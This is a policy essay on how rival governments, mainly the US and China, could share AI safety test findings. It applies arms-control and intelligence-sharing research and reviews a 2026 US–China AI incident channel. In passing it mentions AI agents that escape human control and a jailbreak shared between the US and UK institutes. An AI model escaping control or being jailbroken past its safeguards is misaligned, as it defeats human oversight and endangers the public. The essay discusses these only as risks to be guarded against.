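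Arms races are expensive, and two states would often both be better off if they agreed to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely do so because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Inspectors who visit a military base to check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman object that inspections could remove this fear.

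Coe and Vaynman built a model of two states, A and B. B can arm in secret, and A wants to prevent it. If B refuses inspections, A has to rely on its own spies and satellites. In slightly simplified notation, a deal without inspections can hold if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is how much better off the two states together are under the deal than if it collapsed. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment for cheating, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight the states give to the next period.

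The left side is the largest reward B could expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it could expect to gain. The faster B could arm, or the more its new weapons would change the balance of power, the better A's monitoring has to be.

Inspections raise τ, but they also give A information it could use in a war. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to attack B or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. Inspections must reveal enough to deter B from cheating without revealing so much that B is no longer safe. Sometimes no level of openness does both, and then no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to a case where both states can arm, which is closer to the position of the United States and China, and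 find that the main results still hold.

The historical evidence covers three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

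The Iraqi case shows that states can misread a rival's silence. If China refused to share its test results, American officials might conclude that it was hiding a dangerous model when it was hiding its testing methods or the weaknesses of its industry.

Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics, such as opposition from hawks who thought an agreement too weak. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks had grounds to object only because governments had refused inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. The two explanations are hard to separate in AI as well. American opposition to sharing test results with China could come from a real security risk or from politicians' fear of seeming soft.

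AI lacks most of the features that make weapons easy to monitor. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because ships are large and look different from civilian vessels. A developer can copy a model in secret, and the same model can write both ordinary software and attack code. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that cooperation is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and it is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. The most advanced AI models increasingly fit that description.

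Verification is less of a problem for warnings than for promises. If the United States warns China that a type of model has proved dangerous, it doesn't need to open its laboratories to show that it has kept a commitment. The warning only needs to be credible enough for China to take it seriously.

### Bodies that can keep a secret

A government may also be more willing to share information with an international body than directly with a rival. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, point out that states often stay silent about other countries' violations of international rules because disclosure would reveal sensitive information. A satellite photograph of a hidden nuclear site, for example, shows how good the satellite is. A state can report the violation without telling everyone how it knows if an international organization can protect the evidence, analyse it and act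 on it.

Their article *The Disclosure Dilemma* tests this with data on the intelligence states gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They found that states shared more when the agency became better at protecting what it received. The book also uses interviews and data on how 106 international organizations handle sensitive information, according to a short review in *Ethics & International Affairs* (*Secrets in Global Governance*, 2021).

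Carnegie and Carson studied evidence about other states' violations, whereas a government that reports a dangerous result about its own country's model may invite foreign pressure, embarrass one of its companies or reveal a new military tool. Better secrecy reduces some of these risks, but the government might still prefer to stay silent.

The theory fits better when one state tests another's model. Suppose American testers, using private questions based on classified knowledge, found that a downloadable Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen. A confidential body could examine the evidence and warn Beijing without handing over the questions. China could more easily dismiss public criticism from the US institute, which exists partly to promote American AI.

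Carnegie and Carson argue that states withhold evidence to protect sensitive economic information as well as intelligence sources. A developer might likewise accept disclosure to a body with strict rules more readily than to a foreign government.

No suitable body exists for the United States and China. The ten-member network of government testers does not include China, and its members have not publicly agreed on rules for exchanging secrets. A new body would need staff that both governments trusted, and Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may include spies. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a secretive organization was acting on the warnings it received.

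### A worked example with invented numbers

A government should share a finding if the benefit it expects from sharing, *b*, is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the recipient misuses or leaks the finding and *L* is the loss if that happens.

Suppose American testers discover that a model can shut down hospital networks without human help. They could send another government the full transcript, which includes a working attack, or a short notice that a model has crossed an agreed threshold for cyber attacks. The numbers below are invented, and the units of benefit and loss are arbitrary.

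| Message and recipient | Benefit | Chance of misuse | Loss if misused | Expected loss | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript to an ally | 10 | 2% | 200 | 4 | Yes |
| Full transcript to a rival | 10 | 25% | 200 | 50 | No |
| "Threshold crossed" to an ally | 6 | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | Yes |
| "Threshold crossed" to a rival | 6 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 | Yes |

The transcript is more useful than the short notice because the recipient can study the attack and prepare defences. But it is worth sending only if the chance of misuse is below 5% (10/200). The short notice is worth sending if that chance is below 60% (6/10), so states that distrust each other a great deal can still share it.

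A state may have good reason to withhold details even from an ally it trusts almost completely. If the ally's chance of misuse rose from 2% to 3% and the other numbers stayed the same, sending the transcript would still bring a net benefit of 4 (10 − 6), but sending only the short notice would bring 5.7 (6 − 0.3).

The case for warning the rival is more fragile than it looks in the table. The rival may think the notice is a trick to slow down its developers. If the chance that it takes the warning seriously is only 40%, the benefit falls from 6 to 2.4, just below the expected loss of 2.5. A short notice also reveals that the ability is within reach, which might encourage the rival to pursue it. If that raised the possible loss from 10 to 30, the expected loss would be 7.5 and the government should stay silent.

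The benefit of sharing a finding also depends on the kind of danger. A state gains from warning a rival about AI agents that escape control or models that could help terrorists, because the harm could spread to its own territory. It has little reason to announce that a model is good at breaking into the rival's military networks.

Both governments would also have to understand the threshold the same way. Scores depend on the number of attempts and the computing budget, so rivals would need to agree on a test procedure before a short notice could mean much.

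### Nuclear secrets and missile data

The United States has cut off information sharing with Britain before. British scientists worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, ended almost all sharing of nuclear weapons information with other countries. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and had developed a hydrogen bomb by 1957. In 1958 Congress relaxed the law, and the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear weapons cooperation that is still in force. The two countries remained close allies throughout the break, which lasted about 12 years, so an interruption is weak evidence that two states cannot share secrets. Britain also regained access after showing that it could build nuclear weapons alone and had knowledge to offer. China has advanced AI models, which gives it something to trade, but the United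 States had no comparable reason to want a stronger China.

Rivals have exchanged sensitive military data too. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia told each other twice a year how many long-range nuclear missiles and bombers they had and where they kept them. They also sent notices when they moved or changed these weapons, more than 25,000 by early 2023. The exchange continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. But Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after its full invasion of Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty is a better precedent for sharing short notices than for sharing transcripts, because knowing where a missile is does not teach anyone how to build one. Satellites also helped each side check the other's numbers, but there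 is still no similar way to check a test score from a closed AI laboratory.

### Research that rivals could do together

Governments could also cooperate on the methods and tools of AI safety without exchanging findings about particular models. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of research: verification mechanisms, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous abilities, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm.

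Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, for example for running a test or responding to an incident. However, Bucknall and colleagues warned that work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations could leak information relevant to national security.

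The American and British record fits this ranking fairly well. The UK institute published its Inspect testing framework but not its biology findings on Sonnet and o1. Chinese testers could adopt Inspect without asking permission, and although they might worry about hidden flaws in foreign software, they could read the code before running it.

Verification research could also ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. If inspectors could confirm that a model stayed below a limit without seeing its weights, its outputs or the test questions, greater transparency would do little harm to the inspected state's security. Rivals could work on such a method before they agreed on any limit. Cheating would be hard to prevent, particularly because a developer could show inspectors a weaker model than the one it really used.

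### The US–China channel since September 2026

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials described their views on AI's risks, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

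The White House and the Chinese government made nearly identical announcements. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of talks would be in November.

The US and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the White House gave no start date and did not specify which incidents should trigger a message or what the message should contain, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread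 of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These dangers could hurt both countries, so each could benefit from warning the other.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about when to send a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

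Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, or it might have nothing to pass on. He suggested that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes could run the channel, and he thought its survival would depend on how well the governments protected sensitive information.

On 10 November Bessent went further and said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Best practices are methods, so this is close to the cooperation on protocols that Bucknall and colleagues considered suitable. The remark doesn't commit either country to reveal its test results.

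Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither leader announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

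Five days later, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The governments had set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that meeting took place, and neither government is known to have sent a warning through the channel.

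It is too early to call this a failure. The talks were set for only nine weeks after the agreement, and the American and British institutes took almost three months to make their first known transfer. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, was less hopeful. He told a panel covered by VOA that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, though he expected talks to help both understand the risks.

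Disputes unrelated to AI safety may also disrupt the channel. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the September talks, and officials were preparing the next round through the two countries' trade consultations, 聯合新聞網 reported. This gives the dialogue support from senior officials but exposes it to arguments over tariffs and minerals. The US government suspended its technology deal with Britain over trade in December 2025, and it could suspend the dialogue with China for the same reason. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The leaders still met and talked about AI, so the dialogue can continue despite at least some hostile decisions.

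### Which kinds of sharing the case bears on

The US–UK case is more relevant to some kinds of sharing between rivals than to others.

| Kind of sharing | Evidence from the US–UK case | Likely consequence for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Developers granted it voluntarily, and the US government interrupted it | Very unlikely without a binding agreement |
| Full transcripts and private test questions | No confirmed exchange between the institutes | Unlikely, especially for cyber and biology |
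| Details of safeguard failures | British staff shared a working jailbreak with the Americans | Possible after a developer has fixed the flaw |
| Testing software and general methods | Both institutes used and improved each other's public tools | Possible now |
| Notices that a model has crossed a threshold | No known use of such notices | Little evidence either way |
| Warnings about incidents | No known exchange through the institutes | Little evidence either way |

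The evidence about access is the strongest. The United States restricted an ally's access partly because it wanted to secure its own systems first, and that reason would apply more strongly to China. Anyone designing an international regime should assume that governments will not let a rival's testers use their companies' unreleased models, and should look for evidence that doesn't depend on such access.

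The case is weaker evidence about short warnings. The institutes could often test the same model, so each would have learned less from a bare notice that the model had crossed a threshold than from its own tests. Rivals without access to each other's models would find such a notice more valuable, so the lack of these notices between the allies doesn't mean that rivals would refuse to send them.

The case also does not test binding rules, because the 2024 memorandum appears to have contained none. A treaty could require governments to report certain results, and national laws could require companies to supply them. States might still cheat or withdraw, as Russia did from the New START exchange, but a case of two institutes sharing information voluntarily cannot show how often.

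Public incident reports are another way to warn a rival. Chinese testers could read the UK institute's account of its July 2026 accident as easily as American testers could, and change their own procedures. Publishing such reports needs no agreement between governments, but it is too slow for an attack that is still spreading and unsafe for a flaw that nobody has fixed.
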